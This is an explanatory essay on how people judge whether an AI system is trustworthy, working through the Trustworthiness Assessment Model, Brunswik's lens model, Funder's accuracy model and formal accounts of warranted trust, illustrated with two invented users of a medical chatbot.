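# How People Judge Whether an AI System Is Trustworthy

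## What is the difference between being trustworthy and seeming trustworthy?

Trustworthiness assessment is the process of judging how much an AI system deserves trust. People cannot directly observe most of the system's real quality. A chatbot user sees answers, a tone, perhaps a company logo or a published test score, and infers the rest. These inferences can be wrong, leading people to trust poor systems or reject good ones. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) proposed the Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM) in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* to describe how people get from what they see to what they conclude. Much of the model's vocabulary comes from older research on trust between colleagues at work and on trust in machines such as autopilots.

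KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by an American health policy organisation, found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Anna and Ben, two invented users of the same medical chatbot, both judge it without knowing its error rate. Anna asks it about a rash, likes how fluently it writes, and does what it recommends. Ben has asked it ten questions, caught one wrong answer about a drug he happens to know well, and given up on it.

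Ben seems to have the better evidence, but it is weak. Suppose each answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A chatbot with a 5% error rate will make exactly one mistake in ten answers about 32% of the time. With a 20% error rate, the figure is about 27%. So finding one mistake in ten answers barely helps Ben distinguish a good chatbot from one that errs four times as often. He could also only catch mistakes on subjects he already knew.

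### Five things that go by the name of trust

Actual trustworthiness is how well the chatbot meets a given user's standards for a given task at a given time. Schlicker and colleagues call it latent, meaning nobody can observe it directly. Even the developer, who can run thousands of test questions, sees only a sample of what users will ask. Perceived trustworthiness is how well the user thinks the chatbot meets those standards. Anna's is high and Ben's is low. If they have the same standards and ask the same kind of question, and the chatbot works equally well for both, at least one of them is mistaken.

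Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, because that trust comes from the impressions people form.

Ben may also just be a wary person. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, called a person's general willingness to trust others the propensity to trust. They treated it as a stable trait that matters most before the person has any information about the particular party they are deciding whether to trust. People with a high propensity to trust are not necessarily gullible, according to some of the evidence Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in automation*. In one experiment on automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a scale of complacency caught 53.4%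 of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they offer this only as a possibility worth investigating.

Mayer and colleagues defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The trustor expects the other to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on the other even without the means to monitor or control them. Being vulnerable implies that the trustor has something to lose. It also distinguishes trust from prediction. An employee may be certain that a boss punishes whoever brings bad news, and therefore say nothing. Similarly, Ben could learn which questions the chatbot gets wrong without becoming any more willing to depend on it for those.

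Reliance is acting on the output, as Anna does when she buys the cream. According to Mayer and colleagues, a person risks nothing by being willing to be vulnerable, and takes on risk only by acting. They proposed that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive in the situation, and act if the trust is greater.

Researchers disagree about where trust belongs in this chain. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They warn against treating trust as an intention or a behaviour, because workload and an operator's self-confidence also shape what people intend and do. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is closer to an intention. The difference matters little for Anna and Ben, but more for anyone writing a questionnaire. Existing questionnaires already blur the boundaries. Everett and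 colleagues note that scales of trust in AI often include questions about whether a system is reliable, which measure perceived trustworthiness. They doubt that a clean separation is possible, or even desirable. Still, ratings of a system's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust in it, which is a reason to keep both terms.

### What the judgement is about

Mayer and colleagues divided perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See matched each to a kind of information about a machine.

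| Facet in people (Mayer and colleagues) | Basis in machines (Lee and See) | What Anna might ask about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a particular domain | Performance: what the system does and how reliably | How often does it get rashes right? |
| Integrity: keeping to principles the trustor accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it arrive at its advice in a medically sound way? |
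| Benevolence: wanting to do the trustor good, profit aside | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Did its makers mean it for patients, or for something else? |

The facets of trustworthiness can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine a would-be mentor who is brilliant and honest but has no particular attachment to the junior employee, who might then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who doesn't understand how the company works could also do real damage. Ability also varies by domain, so a chatbot that is excellent on drug interactions may be poor on rashes.

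People also use one basis for trust to infer another. Lee and See describe users who watch a machine perform and infer how it works inside, or who learn what the designers intended and estimate from that how it will perform. They report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and fragile when it rests on only one. This would explain why Ben lost trust after one wrong answer, if all he had to go on was a run of correct ones.

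Benevolence is the facet of trustworthiness that is awkward to apply to a machine. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party that the trustor sees as acting by choice. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers draw the same line for AI and call trust in it "conceptual nonsense". These philosophers argue that genuine trust requires a trustee who can have good will or respond to commitments, and that people can only rely on a chatbot as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whatever it is. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding gives psychologists a good reason to keep studying trust in AI, but it doesn't refute the philosophers'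 argument.

Mayer himself later gave a different answer. *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, which he wrote with Singh, considers the AI together with the organisation that runs it and attributes benevolence to the combination. Its example is a bank whose mortgage system favours married applicants. A married couple who disapprove of such discrimination could judge the system high in benevolence towards them but low in integrity. For a medical chatbot this seems the more useful answer, since a company with its own interests runs the software and Anna can sensibly ask what that company wants from her.

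### When trust and reliance come apart

Anna's behaviour looks like trust, but it might have another cause. Perhaps the nearest doctor is two hours away or charges more than she can afford. Mayer and colleagues observed that people without alternatives may act as if they trust someone when they do not. Singh and Mayer object to a definition of trust in AI as reliance for this reason. Schlicker and colleagues add that time pressure and the influence of what others are doing can also lead people to rely on a system.

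People can have good reasons to use a convenient source they doubt, so the number of chatbot users is weak evidence of how many trust what they read. In KFF's poll, most people who had asked AI about their health wanted quick, immediate advice. Some, particularly younger adults, also used it because they had trouble affording or getting care. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, found that users generally consider the information useful. Earlier Pew research found that they were more likely to call it convenient than accurate.

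The opposite case, trust without reliance, usually comes from high stakes. Anna may trust the chatbot as much as ever and still drive to the hospital when her father has chest pain, because the perceived risk now exceeds her trust. Lee and See also mention practical causes: an operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Lack of time can therefore lead people to use a machine or avoid it, depending on whether using it is faster.

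Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 crowd workers and found that their ratings of health sources did not match their behaviour. Perceived quality and trust varied little between chatbots, search engines and health websites, yet only 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information followed the advice, a lower rate than for the other online sources. Yun and Bickmore interpret this as caution. However, only 12 of the 63 cross-checked the advice, also a lower rate than for the other sources, and cautious people would probably check more. Sixty-three users are too few to settle whether caution is the explanation. In a study across several cultures, Everett and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their own judgements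 about as much after advice from either.

### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is trusting a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", link each to a kind of harm. Overtrust can lead to misuse, where people rely on a machine in conditions it cannot handle. They cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned and then ran aground. Undertrust can lead to disuse, where people reject a capable machine. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. In medicine, disuse can be just as serious as misuse, for instance when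 a patient ignores a correct warning to seek help at once.

People make both errors when judging medical chatbots. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about common health problems. Ten contained accurate advice and five inaccurate. Participants' trust ratings were about two points lower, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was wrong. Even so, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that a given piece of wrong advice was accurate, with the highest share for advice about a headache with visual disturbance. Between 3.5% and 30% disagreed that a given piece of correct advice was accurate. These figures are rough, because Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate without a clinician, and participants reported what they would do in imagined situations.

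Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of research on user trust, explain that lowering everyone's trust would reduce overtrust but also make people rely less on the system when it is right. Users instead need to be able to find reasons against relying on it in the particular case where it is wrong. Visser and colleagues favour treating distrust as a separate dimension from trust, so that someone can have plenty of both, as in the phrase "trust but verify". They concede that empirical tests of the idea are scarce.

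### Where the older models begin

To say that Anna overtrusts the chatbot, we have to compare her trust with something outside her mind, and Mayer and colleagues' model does not include that comparison. Their diagram runs from factors of perceived trustworthiness to trust, risk-taking and outcomes, then loops back, because a good or bad result changes how the trustor sees the trustee. On integrity, they wrote explicitly that the perceived level matters, rather than the reasons behind the perception. That was enough to explain when one person will take a risk on another, which was their purpose. But the model can explain why two people hold opposite views of the same chatbot only by saying that their perceptions or propensities to trust differ.

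Lee and See went further by comparing trust with the automation's true capabilities, and their diagram includes a step in which the user takes in information and forms beliefs. Schlicker and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they knew of no research that explicitly described how a person gets from a system's actual trustworthiness to a perception of it, or which factors make that perception accurate. This is a little unfair to Lee and See, who had at least identified the step. The TrAM describes it in more detail by placing actual trustworthiness before Mayer and colleagues' chain and connecting the two with cues, the observable pieces of evidence about a system. Anna's cue was fluent prose and Ben's was a wrong answer. In the model, the accuracy of their judgments depends on how strongly such cues are related to the chatbot's real quality, whether better ones were available, whether the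 user noticed them, and how the user weighed them.

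## How does a person get from cues to a judgement of trustworthiness?

Schlicker and colleagues based the part of the TrAM that concerns a single person on two older theories. Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, argued that people infer what they cannot observe from imperfect signs. David Funder, who studies how people judge one another's personalities, worked out what must happen for such an inference to be accurate.

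### The lens model

Brunswik wanted to know how people perceive an object's size or distance from only the image on the retina. The image is an unreliable guide, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. His lens model places the hidden property on one side, the person's judgement on the other and the cues in between, like a lens through which the person views the object. According to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, the idea of the lens came from his colleague Fritz Heider, who had little interest in the experiments and measurement that Brunswik made central.

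Each cue in the model is linked to both the hidden property and the person's judgement. Brunswik called the strength of the first link the cue's ecological validity. The strength of the second shows how closely the person follows the cue. Cues also correlate with each other, so a person who already has one may learn little from the next. Accuracy is the correlation, over many cases, between a person's judgements and the true values of the property.

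Kenneth Hammond extended the model beyond perception research in 1955. He had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, so a typical clinician's estimates accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores. The errors could have arisen because the responses carried little information about IQ or because the clinicians read them badly, so Hammond also measured how each cue related to the scores and to the estimates. Later researchers developed the lens model equation, which divides accuracy into parts due to the task and parts due to the judge.

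Brunswik thought that people's errors were partly their own fault but mainly caused by undependable cues. A cue can have causes other than the property it is supposed to indicate. A chatbot may write fluently about rashes because it has a lot of information about them or because it writes fluently about everything, and Anna can't tell which by reading the prose carefully.

### Funder's four hurdles

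Psychologists did little research on the accuracy of personality judgements between about 1955 and the mid-1980s, partly because they could not agree on how to tell whether a judgement was right. Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, published in 1995, helped organise the research that followed. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter from his W. W. Norton textbook, explains the model with the example of judging whether someone is brave.

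Correctly judging that someone is brave takes four steps, all of which have to succeed. The person first has to do something relevant to courage, such as running into a burning building to save a family. The rescue then has to be available to the judge, who will learn nothing from it if it happens out of sight. The judge also has to detect it, and might not if their glasses are broken. Finally, the judge has to use the information correctly by concluding that the rescuer is brave.

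Funder's main practical point is that attempts to improve people's judgement usually teach them to reason better, which helps only with utilisation. A course in logic won't help a boss whose outbursts at bad news keep employees from reporting their mistakes. The situation in which people observe someone also affects how accurately they judge. Strangers are poor at judging how neurotic someone is, and *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* tested whether this is because neurotic people have little occasion to show it in ordinary situations. The researchers filmed 50 people in a socially stressful situation and in three situations less relevant to neuroticism, then showed the recordings to separate groups of strangers. Those who watched the stressful situation judged neuroticism more accurately.

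Another experiment, by Funder and Melinda Blackman, gives a reason not to treat agreement as accuracy. Observers watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of someone in conversation, then described that person's personality. With more video, their descriptions came closer to the person's own (the average correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.27), but their agreement with each other hardly changed (0.24 and 0.26). Funder explains that observers start out with the same stereotypes, so they agree even where they are wrong. Thousands of users could likewise agree about a chatbot and be wrong, if they all admire it for the same misleading reason.

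### What changes when the trustee is a machine

Schlicker and colleagues kept Brunswik's cues and Funder's four conditions but changed the meaning of relevance. For Funder, the person being judged has to do something relevant. In the TrAM, relevance is how strongly a cue correlates with actual trustworthiness, which is close to Brunswik's ecological validity. The change makes sense because many cues to an AI system's quality, such as a manual or a company's logo, are not things the system does.

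*A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* explains that the realistic approach to personality judgement assumes there is in principle an objective truth about a person's trait, which researchers approximate by combining several criteria. On that assumption, two observers who disagree about whether someone is talkative cannot both be right. An AI system also has objective characteristics, such as its error rate on a particular set of questions, but its actual trustworthiness depends on how well those characteristics meet a given trustor's standards. Two users with different standards can therefore reach opposite verdicts on a chatbot without either making a mistake.

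The standards also affect which cues people look for. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a user who cares about privacy reads the terms and conditions, while one who cares less just accepts them. Funder's model has no equivalent of these standards, but his advice to draw people out by asking questions also assumes the judge can look for cues.

### From a hidden facet to a visible cue

A cue is any observable information that someone could use to judge a system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues' examples include the look of the interface, the time a system takes to respond, a crash, a particular output, a reported accuracy figure, an explanation and a company's logo. Cues can also come from other people, as when a colleague recommends a system. A cue may be only weakly related to a system's quality, or unrelated to it.

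A system's actual trustworthiness consists of facets such as ability, which have narrower facets of their own, such as accuracy. Users cannot observe accuracy directly, but they can see cues such as a test result in the manual or a handful of answers. From these cues, a user infers how accurate the system is, then how able it is, and finally how trustworthy it is. The cues a user relies on may not come from the system's accuracy, however. In one of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a user infers accuracy from a colleague's testimony that is unrelated to how accurate the system is.

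Schlicker and colleagues prefer the term "trustworthiness cues" to the older "trust cues". A test result, for example, is evidence about the system whether or not it leads the user to trust it. The wording matters to designers because a feature that increases trust in a bad system would count as a successful trust cue, even though it fails as a trustworthiness cue.

### Four ways for the chain to break

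Suppose Anna tests the medical chatbot only on paper cuts and mild sunburn. Good and bad chatbots handle these equally well, so the answers have almost no relevance to how it would handle a difficult rash. She can see the answers, reads them attentively, and rightly concludes that she has learned very little from them. Relevance is the only condition that has failed, and she remains uncertain as a result.

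People often rely on cues that are irrelevant to a system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-like design. Users tend to trust systems with a human manner more, although developers can give any system that manner, whatever its abilities. This is a failure of utilisation as well as relevance, because a user who interpreted the cue properly would ignore it.

A relevant cue can be unavailable even to someone who would notice and understand it. Suppose the developer trained the chatbot almost entirely on the records of adult patients, and Anna wants to ask about her small daughter. The makeup of the training data is highly relevant to her, but the company hasn't published it. Anna can't change that, though she could treat the missing information as a reason for caution.

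If the company does publish the fact, but behind a faint link that Anna overlooks because her daughter is crying, the cue is available but Anna hasn't detected it. Schlicker and colleagues use a similar example of training data behind a barely visible hyperlink, and they list time pressure, mood and limited attention among the reasons a user might miss a cue. The difference between availability and detection matters because a company can truthfully claim to have disclosed something that hardly any user will see.

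Utilisation is the hardest condition to check, because the right weight for a cue depends on what else the user knows. Ben gave up on the chatbot after catching one wrong answer in ten. Suppose he could check all ten answers, and had thought beforehand that the chatbot was equally likely to have an error rate of 5% or 20%. One mistake in ten is slightly more probable at the lower rate, so he should now think it 54% likely that the chatbot's error rate is 5%. Ben saw and noticed a relevant cue, but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

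But suppose the question about the drug was the only one Ben knew enough to check. A single checked answer is four times as likely to be wrong with the worse chatbot, so finding an error should lower the probability that he has the better one from 50% to 20%. In that case, his loss of confidence was reasonable. A researcher who recorded only that Ben saw an error and stopped using the chatbot could not tell whether he had used the cue well.

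### How the conditions combine

Funder's account implies that the conditions do not simply add up, since strength in three of them cannot make up for the complete failure of the fourth. Letzring (2019), in *The Realistic Accuracy Model*, treats the stages as both necessary and multiplicative. If each condition had a score from 0 to 1 and accuracy were their product, a score of 0.8 on all four would give

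0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

So a process that works fairly well at every step could still produce a rather inaccurate judgement. Because the conditions are multiplied together, improving the weakest one also helps most. With availability at 0.2 and the others at 0.8, the product is about 0.10. Making detection perfect would raise it only to 0.13, while doubling availability would raise it to 0.20.

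These numbers only illustrate the logic. Nobody has a common scale for scoring both relevance, which is a correlation, and detection, which is whether a user notices a cue. The calculation also treats the cues as a single cue, but a user who misses one may notice another that carries much the same information.

Some evidence from personality research suggests that the two sides of the model depend on each other. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2018) examined four large samples and found that good judges formed more accurate impressions when the people they were judging were easy to read. If the judge's skill and the target's readability were added together, skill would help equally with everyone. The result is consistent with multiplying the two, but also with many other rules in which one side limits the other.

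In an analysis by Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz, reported in W. W. Norton's chapter, 380 participants differed about five times as much in how easy they were to read as in how well they read others. If the same were true of AI systems and their users, making systems easier to read would do more good than training people to read them. But the participants were judging other people, so the finding may well not apply to AI.

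Schlicker and colleagues agree with Funder that all four conditions determine accuracy, but they adopt no formula. They expect cues to combine in a complex, non-linear way, so that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, could strongly shift a judgement. They leave the details to experiments, which is sensible for a paper without its own data, but this means the TrAM cannot yet predict how much a given cue will change a user's judgement.

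### Anna fills in her list

Schlicker and colleagues compare a trustor's standards to a list of requirements with a box beside each. All the boxes are empty before any assessment. The trustor then ticks a box if the system seems to meet the standard, crosses it out if the system seems not to, and leaves it empty if uncertain.

Suppose Anna has another rash and goes back to the medical chatbot, but judges it more carefully this time. Five things matter to her. She can judge two of them from the chatbot's first answer, which is easy to follow and ends with a list of symptoms that should send her to a doctor. She then compares the advice with a leaflet from her pharmacist. Because she cares about privacy, she also checks the terms of service and learns that the company may store her questions and use them for training. Finally, she wonders whether the chatbot favours products that its owner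 sells, but she finds no evidence either way.

| What Anna wants | Cue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations she can follow | A clear first answer | Met |
| Warnings when a symptom may be serious | A list of symptoms that need a doctor | Met |
| Correct advice about common rashes | Agreement with the pharmacist's leaflet | Met |
| Privacy for her questions | Terms that let the company store and reuse them | Not met |
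| No bias towards the owner's products | None found | Uncertain |

Anna's three ticks are not equally well supported. She can judge for herself whether she understands an answer, so that cue is highly relevant. Her tick for correct advice rests on a single comparison, and a chatbot that is often wrong about rashes could easily have got this one right. A more cautious user might have left that box empty. Under the TrAM, a trustor may be unsure whether to mark a box, but a tick doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

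Few people would judge trustworthiness this explicitly. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to state their standards, may not know which cues influenced them, and may not want to assess the system at all. This makes the model hard to test by asking people what they did. Someone who says they checked the advice against a leaflet may actually have made up their mind when they saw the website's clean design.

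### The two thresholds

To connect this judgement with trust, Schlicker and colleagues picture it as a circle that is at first filled with uncertainty. As the assessment proceeds, perceived trustworthiness fills a growing share clockwise from the top, perceived untrustworthiness fills the next share, and the rest remains uncertain. If Anna's five standards count equally, which the model does not require, the shares are 60% met, 20% not met and 20% uncertain.

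The trust threshold is the minimum share of perceived trustworthiness that a person needs before being willing to be vulnerable to the system. A person's propensity to trust shifts this threshold. Say that Anna needs 50% and Ben, who is warier, needs 70%. Even if Ben had the same standards and gave the same five verdicts as Anna, she would trust the chatbot and he would not.

In practice, it may be difficult to separate how much evidence a person needs before trusting a system from how they judge the evidence they see. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes to automation influence how they use cues. A wary user might therefore need more favourable cues and also judge fewer cues to be favourable. Researchers could not distinguish these effects by measuring only whether people trusted the system in the end.

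By trusting the chatbot, Anna accepts its poor privacy, her ignorance about its owner's products, and the risk that some of her judgements may be wrong. Even a perfect assessment would leave her somewhat vulnerable, because a good system can fail in ways nobody could have foreseen.

Whether she acts on the advice depends on a separate threshold for reliance, which rises with the perceived risks and falls with the perceived benefits. If the chatbot recommends a cheap cream, she might need a share of only 55%, so she buys the cream. If it tells her to stop taking a prescribed medicine that could be causing the rash, she might need 90%, so she calls her doctor instead. Her opinion of the chatbot and her trust in it are the same in both cases.

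If the benefits are large enough, the threshold for reliance could fall below the threshold for trust. This could happen if Anna can't sleep for itching and no pharmacy is open. Schlicker and colleagues say that a person who passes the trust threshold starts to consider relying on the system, which suggests that trust comes first. But they also recognise that people sometimes rely on systems because of their situation, without trusting them. We could naturally describe Anna's night-time use of the chatbot as reliance without trust, though the picture of the circle doesn't settle the matter.

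In the circle, a known fault also has the same effect as an unanswered question. Only the share of perceived trustworthiness counts towards either threshold, so it makes no difference whether another 40% is uncertain or not met. For many people it would make a difference. Anna might accept not knowing whether the company sells her data, but refuse to use the chatbot once she knew that it did. Schlicker and colleagues could reply that such a discovery would weigh heavily enough to shrink the share of perceived trustworthiness, since they don't expect cues simply to add up. Visser and colleagues' proposal to treat distrust as a separate dimension would deal with the case more directly, because strong evidence against a system would then have its own effect.

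Passing both thresholds also doesn't show that the answer Anna received is correct. If the chatbot is right about 95% of rashes, she still has to decide whether hers is among the other 5%, and she needs cues about this answer to do so, such as a symptom it has overlooked. Suppose she finds nothing wrong, buys the cream, and the rash fades within a week. That gives her another cue, though a weak one, since many rashes fade without treatment. Brunswik drew an arrow from the judgement back to the person to represent this kind of feedback.

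## What would it mean for such a judgement to be accurate?

In the TrAM, Anna's assessment of the medical chatbot is accurate if she has marked the boxes on her list as she would with perfect knowledge of the system. Ben's list may differ from hers, so Schlicker and colleagues hold that a system has a separate actual trustworthiness for each person who assesses it, which is probably the most disputable claim in their model.

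### One system, many trustworthinesses

Schlicker and colleagues separate what a system is like from whether that is good enough. The facts about a system, such as its training data and the company behind it, are the same for everyone, even if nobody knows all of them. Whether the system is good enough depends on a person's standards.

One example is medical diagnosis. A novice and an expert both ask whether the system will produce better results than they would. The novice might be satisfied with 85% accuracy, while the expert might insist on 95%. A system that is right 90% of the time is then good enough for the novice but not for the expert, even if they agree on all the facts.

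In another example, two people both want a system to classify melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. The system is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard for only one of them. A published average could hide this. If nine in ten test images showed light skin, the overall accuracy would be

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%,

which looks good enough for both.

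In these examples, trustworthiness is relative to the person, as a shoe's fit is relative to the foot, but people can still be wrong about it. The novice could overestimate his own skill and wrongly reject a system that would outperform him. Someone who thinks trustworthiness is objective could accept both examples by specifying that the system is less accurate than this expert, or less than 90% accurate on this patient's skin.

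The claim is harder to accept when people want different things. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people who both say that a system should be fair. One means that it should treat everyone equally, and the other means that people who contribute more should receive more. They may not notice that they disagree. A system that satisfies one may fail the other, and learning more about the software would not settle whose idea of fairness is right.

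### Can people become accurate by expecting less?

Actual trustworthiness changes when the system or the trustor's standards change. A developer can improve a system, or a virus can mutate so that software for detecting it becomes less accurate. A doctor who gets better at diagnosis may start to expect more from the software. Schlicker and colleagues say that trustors who lower their standards increase the system's actual trustworthiness. They think lowering standards could be useful for people who expect machines to be nearly perfect.

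Lower standards raise both actual and perceived trustworthiness, so they do not automatically make a judgement accurate, but they can. Suppose the chatbot is right about 90% of rashes, and Anna believes it is right about 97%.

| Accuracy Anna requires | Her verdict | Correct verdict | Is her assessment accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Met | Met | Yes |
| 95% | Met | Not met | No |
| 99% | Not met | Not met | Yes |

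Anna is wrong about the chatbot by seven percentage points in every row, but her mistake changes the verdict only in the middle one. Someone who demanded either almost nothing or perfection would nearly always be accurate. An accurate verdict may therefore be weak evidence of how well a person understands the system.

Schlicker and colleagues reply to a related worry, that standards vary too much between people to be useful. They expect people's standards to overlap, even if each person combines and weighs them differently, because culture, law and public debate all shape what people want from AI. The extreme cases are therefore unlikely, since few people want a medical chatbot that is merely polite. But this overlap is a prediction, and the fairness example shows that people can agree they want fairness while meaning different things by it.

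The reply also gives no grounds for calling a standard too low. Schlicker and colleagues say that a person's alternatives help shape their standards. If Anna expects less of the chatbot because the nearest doctor is two hours away, then on their account the chatbot becomes more trustworthy for her. It seems more natural to say that the chatbot is no better, but that she has more reason to use it. The TrAM could represent this through its separate threshold for reliance, as long as her standards stayed fixed.

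### Standards that do not depend on the user

An obvious alternative is to give everyone the same list. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published one in 2019. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, set out its seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
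- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Having undemanding users doesn't make a chatbot more trustworthy under this list. But the requirement of robustness includes "a high level of accuracy", and what counts as high has to depend on the task. A spam filter can make more mistakes than a system that detects cancer and still count as highly accurate.

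Jacovi and colleagues suggest treating each requirement as a possible contract, a behaviour people can expect from the system in a given context. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it, whether or not anyone trusts the system. They insist on making the contract explicit, because even "correct" is ambiguous. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If its mistakes follow a pattern, and an explanation reveals the pattern, users can still learn which answers to believe.

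In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) has the designers decide what the contract contains. They may also set the minimum level at which a system still counts as trustworthy. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) builds on the same approach to explain when an AI system remains the same system over time. The system must keep its function, its requirements and its level of trustworthiness. If Anna's own expectations set the contract, she could turn the chatbot into a different system by expecting less of it, which would be odd.

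However, designers can have low standards too. The company behind the skin-cancer classifier could require 90% accuracy overall and declare the system trustworthy for everyone. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". Ferrario recognises that designers and users may disagree about what makes a system trustworthy, and hopes that more openness about its properties will help.

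It seems best to keep both verdicts, since a system can meet a public minimum and still be wrong for a particular person. The TrAM can describe this by treating the public list as one more set of standards, but it can't explain why that list should ever overrule the person's own standards.

### Trust with the right cause

Someone might trust a good chatbot for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring a person's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring the person's trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

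One example is a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. A large budget can pay for both a good interface and a good model, so the two may often go together. But making the model worse would not change the interface, so the user's trust would stay the same. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the system happens to be trustworthy.

The TrAM, by contrast, defines a cue's relevance by correlation, so a polished interface would be a relevant cue wherever better-funded systems tended to be both more polished and better. If Anna had to choose among twenty unfamiliar chatbots, she could reasonably give the interface a little weight. But once she had chosen one, she could not tell from its interface whether an update had made its answers worse.

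Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways for a system to earn warranted trust. Users may understand how it reasons and find that this matches their idea of good reasoning, much as they might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or they may judge the system by its results, as they might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Results are good evidence only if the test cases resemble the questions users will ask. Anna's questions about paper cuts and sunburn would not meet this condition if she wanted help with a difficult rash.

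### A reliable way of judging

In Ferrario's account, whether a judgement is justified depends on the process that leads a person to it. The account uses credences, which are beliefs held with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a company installs identical copies of a diagnostic system in many hospitals, where they deteriorate as patients and treatments change. At any time, each copy has some objective probability, *r*, of still meeting the designers' threshold. A doctor's credence, *c*, is "vindicated" if it equals *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the doctor should be 80% confident, and complete certainty would be a mistake even if the doctor's copy turned out to be working well.

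A doctor could also arrive at 0.8 by picking a number at random. Ferrario therefore counts a credence as justified only if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce a high proportion of credences satisfying

|*c* − *r*| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small margin of error. This is a reliabilist account, because justification depends on how well a way of judging works in general. It rules out lucky guesses, and it takes account of confidence, which a tick in a box does not.

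The main difficulty is that nobody knows *r*. Ferrario says that *r* is primarily of theoretical use, although researchers could estimate it from a system's history of faults and retraining. Reliabilists also struggle to say which process produced a given belief. Anna's process could be described as comparing an answer with a leaflet, or more narrowly as comparing a single answer about a common rash with a leaflet, and the processes described could have different success rates. Ferrario applies an existing theory to AI and does not claim to solve the general problems of such theories.

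### A formula for trustworthiness

Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of Trustworthiness*, try to combine the real and perceived sides in one number. Like the TrAM, their account treats trustworthiness as a relation between a system and an observer. They define overall trustworthiness as

T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|).

Here Tᵢ is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of qualities the system has out of those it needs to meet people's expectations. Tₚ is perceived trustworthiness, which depends on how closely the system's behaviour matches what the observer expects.

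Strangely, a terrible chatbot that users recognise as terrible scores higher on T than a very good one that they underrate. If a chatbot has only a tenth of the necessary qualities and users see this correctly, its intrinsic value and their rating are both 0.1, and T is 1, the highest possible score. If an excellent chatbot has an intrinsic value of 0.9 but users rate it at 0.5, T is only about 0.71.

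The formula can't capture what people mean by trustworthiness, but it makes more sense as a score for how accurately they judge a system, which is the match that interests Schlicker and colleagues. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for the different qualities a doctor and a patient may value. They also call the sharp line between intrinsic and perceived trustworthiness contentious, since designers choose which "intrinsic" qualities to build in.

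### If machines can only be relied on

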